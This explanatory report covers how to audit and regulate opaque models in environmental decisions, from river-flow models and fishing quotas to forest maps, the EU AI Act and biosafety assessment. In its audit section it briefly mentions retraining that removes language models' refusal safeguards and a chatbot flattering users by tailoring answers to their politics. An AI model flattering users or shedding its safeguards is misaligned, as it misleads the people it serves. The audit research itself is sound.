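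Looking for a simpler model has at least become faster. Xia used the AI agents Claude Code and Codex to develop and test candidate equations, which cut the time between spotting an error and having a trained candidate to hours. Xia often had to redirect the agents, so the work still required an expert. If the approach works in other fields, Rudin's concession about expert time will matter less.

### What stays hidden in a hybrid

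Hybrid models place learned parts inside physical equations. In a design by Feng and colleagues (2022), a neural network sets the parameters of HBV and changes some of them every day. Other designs use networks to calculate individual flows of water, or force an LSTM to conserve water mass. Xia reports that the Feng hybrid originally scored within 0.02 of an LSTM by averaging sixteen copies of HBV running side by side. In Xia's own tests, the hybrid trailed the LSTM by about 0.04 in Britain and the United States.

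The physical equations in a hybrid are open to inspection, but the reasons for the parameter values are not. Suppose a model calculates a day's river flow as

Q = kS

where S is the water stored in the soil and k is the share that drains that day. The soil really holds 100 millimetres and 5 drain away, so k should be 0.05. If the model wrongly has 200 millimetres in the soil, the network can choose 0.025 and still get the flow exactly right. The forecast passes validation, and anyone who reads the soil store as a measure of drought is out by a factor of two.

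Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2024) found signs of this problem. According to Xia, the networks in such hybrids fitted the data almost as well after the researchers deliberately damaged the physical structure. An auditor therefore can't treat an accurate flow forecast as evidence that the labelled parts are right. Comparing the stores with soil and groundwater measurements would help, as would checking whether the network can change the parameters daily, since daily changes provide many more opportunities to mask an error.

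CaRT⁺ also has a learned part, a small neural network that sets the 35 parameters based on each catchment's terrain, climate and soil. It sets them only once, so an auditor can print the 35 numbers and run the equations without the network. When the network sets them badly, the error is also easier to trace. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, which was not in the training data, CaRT⁺ predicted 2.7 times the observed volume of water because the parameters did not account for water lost into the underlying rock. The LSTM predicted 1.5 times the observed volume, but it has no such parameter to examine.

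### Process-based models can be opaque too

Defenders of neural networks can reply that process-based models are often hard to follow too, as *Black Boxes and the Role of Modeling* pointed out. Someone who reads every equation may still not know how the whole model will behave. A model with 35 tuned parameters has 595 pairs of parameters that might interact, and one with 200 has 19,900.

Tuning also makes a parameter less likely to match the physical property it is named after. The amount of water soil can hold depends on its porosity multiplied by its depth. A metre of soil with 40% pore space holds 400 millimetres of water, and so do two metres with 20%. Both pairs of values may fit river records equally well, a problem hydrologists call equifinality. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* gives porosity and depth as an example of parameters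 that interact strongly. An agency that finds a soil depth of 2 metres in a tuned model may therefore be reading a value that reproduces the river's flow but differs from the soil's actual depth.

Xia accepts a version of this criticism, writing that further evidence is needed that the individual processes are physically real, including measurements of soil moisture, groundwater and evaporation. The equations could also stop fitting if the climate or land use changes permanently, because they average over the conditions of the training period.

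Still, critics can test a process-based model's named parameters against the catchment. If the model uses an average soil depth of two metres, somebody can dig to check it. A weight inside an LSTM has no stated physical meaning that could be checked this way. This advantage matters only if somebody does the checking, and a large process-based model that nobody has checked may deserve no more trust than a neural network with the same test score.

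### Setting a fishing quota

A river model predicts, but a fishing quota is a decision, and researchers have proposed letting programs learn to make such decisions by reinforcement learning. This means learning by trial and reward. In a task by Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), the program observes the size of a fish stock, sets a quota and receives the catch as its reward. It searches for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state of the stock, with the highest expected value of

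r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is this year's catch, r₁ is next year's, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later catches count for less. The program trains on a simulated stock, so its early mistakes don't wipe out real fish.

The traditional alternative can be a single line. Constant escapement means leaving a fixed amount of fish, E, in the sea and catching only what exceeds it:

quota = N − E if the stock N is above E, and otherwise zero

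If E is 50,000 tonnes, a stock of 62,000 tonnes allows a catch of 12,000, and a stock of 45,000 allows none.

A fixed E can become wrong when ocean conditions change. Suppose the stock left after fishing, E, grows by 0.4E(1 − E/K) in a year, where K is the largest stock the sea can support. With K at 100,000 tonnes, leaving 50,000 gives the largest sustainable catch, 10,000 tonnes a year. If warming cuts K to 60,000, leaving 50,000 yields only about 3,300 tonnes a year, while leaving 30,000 would yield 6,000. A program that also observes water temperature could learn to switch between these targets.

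But so could a fisheries manager with a two-line rule, one value of E for cool water and another for warm. Comparing a learned policy with a fixed rule that ignores temperature would credit reinforcement learning with a gain that comes from using temperature data. The learned policy should have to beat the best simple rule that uses the same information. It is most likely to do so when several species, prices and uncertain counts interact and nobody can work out a good rule by hand. In *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) note that reinforcement learning with neural networks has excelled at complex problems that classical methods often can't solve, but they describe its use in environmental decisions as still mostly a proposal.

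How opaque a learned policy is depends partly on how many inputs it has. If the only input is the size of the stock, anyone can run the network at every size and plot the quota as a curve. That curve shows the whole policy, however complicated the network is. With ten inputs at 20 levels each, there are about 10 trillion combinations, too many to chart.

*Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (2023) observes that simple models can often produce good plans, but that planners need extensive validation to confirm this. It suggests checking a plan against separate models, searching for its most likely failures and trying it on a small scale. It also warns that AI projects may be more complex and costly than the task requires.

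### Who defines the problem

Chapman and colleagues are more concerned with who controls the policy than with the size of the catch. Before training starts, somebody decides what the program can observe, which actions it can take and what earns a reward. A program that observes one fish stock will recommend different quotas from one that observes the wider ecosystem. A program that can only set quotas cannot recommend closing a spawning ground for a season. A technology company that supplies the software could shape fisheries policy through these choices, even if officials make the final decisions.

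Whoever chooses E in the one-line rule also has this power, but a simple rule makes the choice easier to dispute. A fisher who thinks 50,000 tonnes is too cautious can argue for 40,000 and work out the effect on this year's quota by subtraction. To dispute a learned policy, the fisher would need the simulation, the reward and enough computing power to train the program again.

Chapman and colleagues also ask who would be responsible if a fish stock collapsed. A negligence claim generally requires that the harm was foreseeable, and a developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen the policy the program learned by interacting with its environment. They cite no case in which this defence succeeded. The defence also looks weaker when the policy stops learning before anyone uses it, as in the fishery task, because the developer could have run the finished policy on thousands of simulated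 stocks first. They recommend involving affected communities in defining the problem, using open software with documented training, and working with environmental lawyers to settle who is responsible.

### Why foresters have been slow to adopt algorithms

*Trustworthy Predictive Algorithms for Complex Forest System Decision-Making* (Rana and Varshney, 2021) reviewed 81 articles and found that forestry had been slow to adopt predictive algorithms. Rana works for the Indian Forest Service, and the review's main example is a program that tells a forest guard where to plant trees. If the program gives no understandable reason for choosing a site, the guard will either ignore the recommendation or plant without conviction. The trees may then die and the money be wasted.

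The guard may also know facts that the program doesn't use. Villagers might graze animals on the site, grow crops there or use it for festivals. If the recommendation were readable, the guard could see that it didn't account for grazing and choose another site. Rudin makes the same point about judges, who can't tell how to adjust a risk score for facts the model left out. Foresters also have to persuade local people, many of whom already distrust them, and telling them that a computer chose the site is unlikely to help.

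The example is hypothetical, and Rana and Varshney don't report a trial in which guards followed readable recommendations more often. Besides opacity, they cite sparse data, unfair outcomes and the difficulty of predicting forests, since a plantation usually takes 15 years or more to become a secondary forest. A simpler model wouldn't fix any of these other problems, and it might leave out even more of the local context. One early-warning model for Australian fires used only weekly climate data and assumed that people had little influence on where fires start, which is easy to understand but could be wrong.

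Rana and Varshney favour interpretable models but, unlike Rudin, also recommend explanation tools for black boxes. They report the view that there is always a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but also cite work on predicting poaching by Kar and colleagues (2017) for the possibility that an interpretable model may perform best. This could happen with small datasets, for example, because simple statistical models often work well with little data, while complex ones may need a lot.

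### When to accept a simpler model

A simpler model is usually the better choice when its inputs are few and meaningful, its accuracy is close to that of the black box, and an official will have to give reasons for the decision. A decision on a permit to draw water from a British river with a long flow record meets these conditions. The median gap in accuracy between CaRT⁺ and the LSTM there is 0.006, and a farmer who loses the permit can ask which store of water ran short.

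The case for simpler models is weaker where people's safety depends on the difference in accuracy. In the 22 dry American catchments that Xia kept out of training, CaRT⁺ had a median NSE of 0.256, while the two LSTMs scored 0.345 and 0.360. None of these scores is good, but a town on such a river would probably get better flood warnings from a neural network. In Britain, CaRT⁺ underestimated the highest flows by about 10%, compared with about 8% for the LSTM, a larger difference than the overall scores suggest.

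For images and sound, there may be no simple model worth using. Few people would try to write a short list of rules to recognise a coyote in a photograph or a bat in a recording. Simplifying only a model's last step doesn't help much. In the cocoa case, the mapping firm could use a short formula, but its inputs would still be the 64 unexplained numbers. A rule based on red and near-infrared light would be readable throughout, but the firm would have to measure how many more farms the rule misclassified.

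Rudin's weaker proposal would show an agency how much performance it would give up by choosing an interpretable model. Every vendor would have to report the score of the best interpretable model it could build, on the same test as its black-box model and separately for dangerous conditions. Vendors might not try very hard to build a good one, so the agency would do better to commission the simple model from someone else.

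An agency can also run both, since models built in different ways are less likely to make the same mistakes. At Hebden Beck in Yorkshire, Xia's LSTM simulated winter floods that never happened, and its NSE was −6.8. CaRT⁺ scored above zero there, as it did in every British catchment it was trained on. A forecaster watching both would have seen their predictions differ and had a reason to check the river.

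## What must an outside audit include, and which rules require one?

An agency that can't replace a black-box model with an interpretable one needs someone other than the developer to audit it. How much the auditor can establish depends on what the developer shares. For many environmental models, the training data and documentation matter more than the weights. Few rules require an outside audit or this disclosure. The European Union's AI Act covers some models used in water and energy supply, and a US memorandum covers some that federal agencies use. Most other environmental uses seem to fall outside both.

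### Levels of access

An auditor has black-box access if they can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The term is easily confused with "black-box model". If a developer published all of a neural network's weights, auditors would have far more than black-box access, but the network would still be a black box to the people relying on it.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish the following levels.

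| Access | What the auditor gets | Checks it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, hand-made trick inputs, explanation tools that only run the model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | A better-guided search for failures |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, permission to retrain | Probes, sparse autoencoders, fast searches for failures |
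| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Checks for biased sampling, leaked test data and careless methods |

White-box access doesn't normally include the training data, so an auditor can have a complete copy of a model without knowing where its training plots were. A published map gives an auditor less than black-box access. In the cocoa case, anyone can look up the 64 numbers for a farm, but they can't alter the satellite image and see how the numbers change.

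### The case against query-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough to audit an AI system, although outside audits of the leading systems relied mainly on them at the time of writing. A model accepts far too many inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and unusual failures tend to occur on inputs nobody thought to test. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. If auditors do find a fault, queries give few clues to its cause.

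An auditor who has the model's weights can search for failures with much less computation. Suppose the auditor wants to know which small changes to a satellite image would most easily switch the model's label from "forest" to "other land". An image of 100 by 100 pixels with three colour bands contains 30,000 values. An auditor who can only query the model can change one value at a time, which takes 30,001 runs including the original image. A single pass of backpropagation, which requires the weights, gives the effect of changing each of the 30,000 values. Casper and colleagues point out that several query-only methods are slow approximations of this calculation.

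White-box access also lets auditors retrain a copy of the model. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have almost entirely undone this training by retraining models on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who only asks questions might see a model refuse to discuss pathogens and not realise that it still contains the knowledge.

Casper and colleagues also think that internal inspection can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Querying the chatbot can only show that it didn't do so in the cases tried. If no classifier can recover a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that is stronger evidence. But a classifier may also fail because it is a poor one, as the first snow probe in the river-flow study was.

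*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access only as the minimum an audit needs, so the two papers are mostly compatible. Queries test the actual system rather than the developer's description of it, work on any type of model, and are easy to repeat.

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from chatbots and image models, where the worry is often that somebody will deliberately provoke a failure. A forest map usually fails by accident, for example because its training plots were clustered. Ploton and colleagues needed the plot locations to check two carbon maps, and the model weights would not have supplied them. If an environmental auditor can get only one thing from a developer, it should probably be the training data.

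### What queries can prove

Auditors cannot determine some properties of a model by querying it. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) call a property testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must either both have it or both lack it. A permit model's reaction to land ownership is testable, but queries cannot establish whether its developer trained it on the plots later used to measure its accuracy, because two models with different training histories could behave identically. An auditor has to check the training records for that.

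For a testable property, the simplest method is random testing. The auditor takes pairs of permit applications that are identical except for the owner, and looks for a pair that gets two different answers. If at least a share ε of all possible pairs would get different answers, the number of random pairs needed to find one with probability 1 − δ is about

(1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 300 pairs.

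Truthful explanations can sharply reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose the permit model is a linear formula that approves or refuses applications, and the developer answers each query with the most similar application that would get the opposite decision. The difference between the two applications is proportional to the formula's weights. If the owner is the same in both, ownership has a weight of zero, so one query is enough to tell whether the model uses ownership. If the model is a decision tree and the developer explains each decision by giving the path through the tree, the auditor may need about as many queries as the tree has nodes. The proofs cover only these two simple kinds of model, and they assume that the developer doesn't lie.

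*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a less cooperative developer, who answers honestly during the audit and then swaps in another model. The new model has to give the same answers to the auditor's questions, since the auditor could ask them again. On all other inputs, it can do anything a model of its type can do.

Suppose a program screens 1,000 farms, half smallholdings and half large estates. An auditor queries it about 50 of each and finds that it refuses 10% of both groups. The developer then installs a model that gives the same answers for those 100 farms but refuses all the other smallholdings and none of the other estates. The program now refuses 91% of smallholdings and 1% of estates, and repeating the auditor's queries would not reveal the change.

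A simple model can't do this so easily, because its answers on 100 farms constrain its answers on the rest. Godinot and colleagues prove that if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no choice of queries protects the auditor better than random sampling. In their experiments on tables of data, more flexible models were also easier to manipulate. The proof concerns yes-or-no decisions and differences between two groups, and it doesn't count against random sampling as a way to measure the model in use on the day of the audit. But it undermines the idea that a query audit remains valid after the auditor leaves. An auditor who can take a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and later compare it with the deployed model doesn't have this problem.

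### The arithmetic of rare failures

Random testing is also a slow way to rule out rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each input, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 1% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. A model that fails once in 20,000 inputs, half the allowed rate, still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests.

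Running 30,000 tests is practical for a program that labels photographs if somebody has already identified the animals in them. A fishery, however, sets its quota only about once a year. Thirty years without a collapse would show only that the annual risk is below roughly 10%, and by then the sea and the model would both have changed. The developer can test a quota program on 30,000 simulated stocks, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulation. Pooling results from real fisheries helps less than the number of quotas suggests. A hundred fisheries supply 300 quotas over three years, but the formula assumes independent tests, and one unusually warm year could make many of those quotas fail at once.

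A second check can reduce the number of tests an audit needs. Suppose a model passes 300 tests, so its error rate is probably below 1%. Human reviewers then catch all of 300 errors that the auditor planted in its output, so they probably miss less than 1% of errors. Together, these results suggest that fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs contain an error that nobody catches. Reaching that figure takes 600 tests, compared with 30,000 if the model is tested alone, though confidence in it is at least 90% rather than 95%. The calculation holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Using a second AI model as the reviewer is therefore risky, because it may miss real errors more often than planted ones. Kelly and colleagues found that models often fail on the same questions.

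### Trade secrets and security

Developers object that outsiders with deep access could leak a model, which would expose the company's trade secrets and might help people misuse the model. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's point is reasonable for source code, which reveals little about what a neural network has learned, but it doesn't justify withholding weights or training data.

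Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard, one of which is technical. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets auditors run their analyses remotely. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to be run on the real model and data. That would suit sensitive environmental data, such as the nest sites of a bird that collectors steal. Designing the interface for remote access is still a research problem. For instance, sharing a few weights is unlikely to do harm, but sharing weights multiplied by the activity passing through them could let somebody reconstruct the model. The proposal therefore includes a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

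Auditors could also work at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. The remaining safeguard is legal and can be modelled on financial auditing, which has confidentiality clauses, common professional standards and laws against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that under such rules auditors need not be more likely than employees to leak secrets. Employees may even pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The researchers concede that it is unclear whether companies could hold visiting auditors to the same discipline as staff without new law.

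These safeguards cost money, and a small mapping firm could struggle to provide a secure room. It could more easily share its plot locations under a confidentiality agreement.

### Chemical safety as a precedent

Regulators of chemicals have worked on this problem for longer than most. They use models called quantitative structure–activity relationships, or QSARs, which predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five kinds of information that should accompany a QSAR before a regulator considers it:

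1. A defined endpoint. The developer states exactly what the model predicts. "Toxicity to fish" is too vague, because the result of a fish test depends on the species, the duration and what the laboratory counts as harm.
2. An unambiguous algorithm. Somebody else should be able to reproduce a prediction from the description.
3. A defined domain of applicability, such as the types of molecule and the range of properties for which the model makes reliable predictions.
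4. Measures of fit, robustness and predictivity. These cover how well the model matches its training data, how it does in internal validation and how accurate it is on chemicals it has never met.
5. A mechanistic interpretation, if possible, meaning a chemical or biological reason why the structure should have the predicted effect.

Regulators learned over nearly two decades of use that a valid model can still make an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds a separate assessment of each prediction. The input must be correct, the chemical must lie within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. The framework divides these requirements into 14 elements. An assessor decides whether the prediction meets each element and rates the uncertainty as low, medium or high. Some elements carry more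 weight, and high uncertainty on any of these makes the whole prediction highly uncertain.

The framework doesn't exclude black boxes. It requires a mechanistic interpretation only "if possible", and an authority may accept a secret algorithm if its assessors can run the software and reproduce the result.

### Assessing one prediction

In a hypothetical case, a pesticide breaks down in water into another chemical. The regulator will impose strict controls if the concentration of that chemical that kills half the fish in a 96-hour test is below 1 milligram per litre. The manufacturer has no fish test results, so it submits a neural network's prediction that this concentration is 1.4 milligrams per litre.

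The regulator first assesses the model. The vendor has documented the endpoint, the training chemicals and the domain. The network is typically wrong by a factor of two on chemicals outside the training data. The vendor keeps the weights secret but lets the regulator run the software. Nobody can offer a mechanistic interpretation. The regulator decides this is enough to move on to assessing the prediction.

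The manufacturer entered the right molecule, and the regulator's own run also gives 1.4. The chemical is inside the domain but close to its edge, so the uncertainty there is medium. Next, the assessor looks up five similar chemicals with reliable fish tests that the network was not trained on. The network's predictions were within a factor of two for four of them. The fifth was ten times more toxic than predicted, and it has the same reactive group of atoms as the breakdown product. That group is known to bind to proteins, and the vendor can't show that the network's predictions reflect this. A second model, built from different data, predicts 0.5.

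Even without the fifth chemical, the prediction of 1.4 could not show whether the true value is above or below the limit of 1, because an error of a factor of two gives a range from 0.7 to 2.8. In a similar example from the OECD, a model predicts a solubility of 0.09 with high uncertainty, and the legal threshold is 0.10. The regulator rejects the prediction and asks for a fish test.

If both models had predicted about 60 milligrams per litre, the regulator might have accepted the result, because even a tenfold overestimate would leave a true value of 6, well above the limit. The network would have been just as opaque, but the decision would not have depended on the part nobody could explain.

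### How far the precedent extends

The framework sets no pass marks, partly because scientists have not agreed on any. Some of its experts wanted guidance on how to measure accuracy on new chemicals, but the group left this out for lack of consensus. Ecologists have a similar disagreement over cross-validation.

It is also guidance, and gets its force from the chemical laws that regulators apply. According to SpecialChem, a trade publication, the framework reflects how the European Chemicals Agency already assessed QSARs under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* (damage to DNA), from the British advisory committee COM, also covers how to choose and justify a model and report its predictions. For DNA-damaging impurities in medicines, an international guideline requires predictions from two different types of model, one based on expert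 rules and the other on statistics.

Guidance from environmental and food-safety agencies on other models is older and looser. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 guidance on environmental models recommends peer review, comparison with data and analysis of uncertainty, but it isn't binding. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 opinion on good modelling practice covers mechanistic models of pesticide effects, not models learned from data. The National Law Review reports that the EPA is now investigating whether AI could screen scientific studies for quality and summarise and evaluate some of the studies in pesticide applications. The five principles were written for models that predict a property of a chemical (the endpoint), which a language model summarising a study doesn't do.

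The OECD's principles transfer better to maps. In the cocoa case, the mapping firm would have to define its endpoint, including whether cocoa under shade trees counts as forest. The domain would be Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability. The firm couldn't give a mechanistic interpretation of the 64 numbers, but under the OECD's approach that alone would not disqualify the map. The exporter would gain most from the separate assessment of each prediction, because somebody would have to check how the map performs on similar farms nearby before refusing the shipment.

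### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as a safety component of certain regulated products, as such a product itself, or through a list of uses. The environment is not among the areas on that list, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

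The closest category is critical infrastructure, which covers water, gas, heating, electricity, digital infrastructure and road traffic, but not forests, fisheries, wildlife or modified organisms. Even in the covered sectors, a system counts only if it is a "safety component". This is one of several conditions that McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes as a narrow gateway.

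The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, based on draft guidelines, gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. A system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is high-risk, as is one that connects water levels to the management of locks for road traffic during floods. A system that forecasts energy demand is not high-risk. Neither is one that warns grid operators of a coming outage, because the operators decide what to do. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because its link to harm is not direct, though it acknowledges that the system's errors could affect grid stability.

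By that reasoning, a flood forecast that only informs officials would probably fall outside the category, even if a town's evacuation depended on it. But the boundary isn't entirely clear, because the Commission includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns, but excludes a similar one whose findings a human operator checks.

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April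 and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

High-risk systems don't usually need an outside audit either. The Act lets providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, and requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it.

### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six areas, according to the definition quoted in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The six areas include health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety, and strategic assets or resources, but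 not ecosystems or species.

This definition is wider than the EU's in one respect, because a system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. An AI flood forecast used as the main basis for a federal evacuation order would seem to qualify. The memorandum doesn't apply to companies, states or charities.

Agencies have to test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and provide a way to appeal. They also have to arrange an independent review, though they use their own process for it. An agency that can't get the code, model or data from a vendor may query the service and observe its outputs, or send the vendor test data and receive the results. Casper and colleagues consider the first option insufficient. The second is weaker still, because the vendor sees the test data and runs the test.

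Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the EPA's one deployed high-impact system had not yet met all the requirements, and that the Department of Commerce, whose agencies forecast the weather and manage ocean fisheries, had posted no update. The EPA had also relabelled a records management system as not high-impact, which removed the requirements, and the Department of Energy did the same with two office assistants. These changes may well have been correct, since none of the three tools seems to decide anything important. But each agency classifies its own systems, and outsiders have little more than a short inventory entry with which to check the classification.

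### Uses that neither rule clearly covers

The table applies both definitions to some common uses. All entries except the first two in the EU column are interpretations of the wording, not official rulings.

| Use | EU AI Act | M-25-21 (federal agencies only) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting sewage overflow into drinking water | High-risk | High-impact if it is a principal basis for a health decision |
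| Forecasting energy demand | Not high-risk | Depends on the decision it supports |
| Flood forecast that informs an evacuation | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-impact |
| Forest map behind a trade or permit refusal | Not listed | Unclear |
| Program that recommends a fishing quota | Not listed | Unclear |
| Language model that drafts an environmental review | Not listed | Probably not, if officials treat it as a draft |
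| Wildlife survey by a charity or company | Not listed | Not covered |

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including large language models, but these concern the model and its developer. They don't make using one in a particular environmental review high-risk.

Other laws still apply to the decisions themselves. For example, countries that have joined the Cartagena Protocol must assess the risks of living modified organisms, and courts can require agencies to disclose some of the evidence behind a decision. Such duties may eventually expose a bad model, but they don't require anyone to audit it before use.

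### An audit from start to finish

An agency can still demand an audit in its purchasing contract. A customs authority could commission one for the forest map in the cocoa case.

The auditor first sets the scope by recording the exact version of the map, the decision it supports and the definition of forest. The authority also sets a pass mark before anyone sees the results, such as requiring that no more than 10% of refused farms turn out to have cleared no forest. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose a mark that the map has already reached.

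Next, the auditor asks for the location and date of every training plot, checks that the firm kept its test plots separate, and marks the regions that don't resemble any of the training plots. Spatial cross-validation costs little and may show that the map is too inaccurate to justify a field trip. If a country has no training plots, the authority can immediately exclude it from automatic refusals.

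The independent field test is the expensive part of the audit. The auditor picks flagged farms at random, without telling the mapping firm which ones, and sends people to check whether forest was cleared. About 385 visits are enough to estimate the share of flagged farms that were flagged wrongly to within five percentage points. Missed clearing is much harder to measure. In the earlier example of 10,000 farms, only 10 of the 9,320 unflagged farms had cleared forest, so 385 random visits to unflagged farms would find none of the 10 about two times in three. The auditor should visit more of the unflagged farms that came close to being flagged, and correct for this oversampling when calculating the overall rate of missed clearing.

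The auditor then runs a stress test on cases chosen to expose errors in the map, such as farms with pruned shade trees, farms beside a neighbour's clearing and places that are cloudy for most of the year. This shows how the map fails, but not how often, because the cases are unusual.

Internal inspection comes late in the audit because it is slow and works best when the auditor has a specific suspicion. If the map keeps flagging farms next to clearings, the auditor can probe a farm's 64 numbers for signs of the neighbour's land and test whether the classification depends on those signs. To test the network that produced the numbers, the auditor would need its developer's cooperation and might have to work on the developer's premises.

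Monitoring starts on the day of release. The authority records a fingerprint of the mapping program's weights and repeats the tests whenever the fingerprint changes. Each year, the authority visits a new random sample of farms, including some whose shipments it accepted, because exporters will not report shipments that were wrongly accepted. The contract should also state the error rate at which automatic refusals stop and name the official who can stop them.

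## How can the risks of an organism designed by an opaque model be assessed?

Assessors can test what an organism does even if nobody can explain why an AI model designed it that way. The missing explanation matters most at the start, when assessors decide which harms to test for. It also matters more if the organism has no natural counterpart or carries many changes.

The main international rules are in the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). It applies to living modified organisms, whether a person or a neural network chose the new DNA. It probably covers most products of synthetic biology, which redesigns organisms using engineering principles. The CBD's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026) cites an earlier finding that organisms from current synthetic biology are similar to living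 modified organisms. Screening DNA orders is a biosecurity check and doesn't replace a risk assessment.

### The steps in the Cartagena Protocol

Annex III of the Protocol sets out how to assess a living modified organism. Suppose a company wants to clean an old pesticide out of farm soil. It asks an AI model for an enzyme that breaks the pesticide down, and the model proposes one that is 300 amino acids long. The closest natural enzyme matches it at only 40% of positions. The company puts the gene for the new enzyme into a common soil bacterium and applies to release the bacterium.

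Assessors start by identifying new traits that could harm biodiversity, while also considering human health. They already know about the intended trait, but enzymes often act on more than one chemical, so the company tests this enzyme on 200 compounds found in soil. It slowly breaks down a flavonoid that clover roots release to attract nitrogen-fixing bacteria, so clover might end up short of nitrogen. The assessors also list a toxic breakdown product, better survival of the bacterium, and transfer of the gene to other bacteria as possible hazards.

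Next they estimate how likely each harm is. To harm clover, the bacterium has to survive in the soil, reach the roots and destroy enough of the flavonoid there. The company can test each of these steps in pots. Gene transfer is harder to rule out because a field contains so many bacteria. The top 20 centimetres of a hectare weigh about 2,600 tonnes, so 100,000 modified bacteria per gram make 2.6 × 10¹⁴ per hectare. If a laboratory watches 10 billion of them for a day and sees no transfers, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10 billion per day, but that still allows up to 78,000 transfers per hectare per day. Most would have no lasting effect because an extra gene is usually a burden, but in a field full of the pesticide it might be an advantage.

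The assessors then estimate the consequences if the harm happens. A farmer can replace the clover's lost nitrogen with fertiliser, but nobody would fertilise clover's wild relatives, and nobody can retrieve the bacteria once they are released.

Regulators often combine likelihood and consequences using a table in which, for example, an "unlikely" harm with "major" consequences is rated a "moderate" risk. Simply multiplying the two can mislead. A 1% chance of losing all the clover in a district has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 1% of it, but the district could easily absorb only the 1% loss.

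Finally, the assessors advise whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. They might require a kill switch, a genetic circuit that makes the bacterium die outside the treatment site. But if one cell in 100 million loses the switch through mutation, 2.6 million cells per hectare will survive. Treating excavated soil in closed tanks would be safer. Monitoring could be fairly easy because the gene's unusual sequence should stand out in a DNA test of the soil.

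If the level of risk is uncertain, assessors can ask for more information or rely on controls and monitoring. Annex III adds that a lack of scientific knowledge doesn't necessarily indicate a particular level of risk or an absence of risk. By that standard, the lack of an explanation for the enzyme's design isn't evidence that the enzyme is safe or unsafe.

### Comparison with the unmodified organism

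Under Annex III, assessors consider a modified organism's risks in the context of the risks the unmodified organism poses in the same environment. In this case, the company could grow clover in three sets of pots and count the root nodules in which bacteria fix nitrogen. If the plants averaged 50 nodules with no added bacteria, 45 with the unmodified bacterium and 36 with the modified one, the modification would account for nine of the 14 missing nodules. The other five would be missing because of adding any bacterium of this kind.

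Comparing a modified organism with unmodified controls works only if the modified organism doesn't affect the controls. Juhas, Bauer-Panskus and Then (2026), in *… far beyond any control or prediction*, describe an experiment by Garcia-Pichel and colleagues (2025) with plants engineered to release a substance that attracts helpful bacteria to their roots. Unmodified plants growing nearby also grew better, because the bacteria around their roots had changed too. If, for example, the modified plants grew 30% more than usual and their neighbours 20% more, comparing the two would show less than a third of the real effect. Using separate plots would fix this, but the experimenters would first have to suspect the problem.

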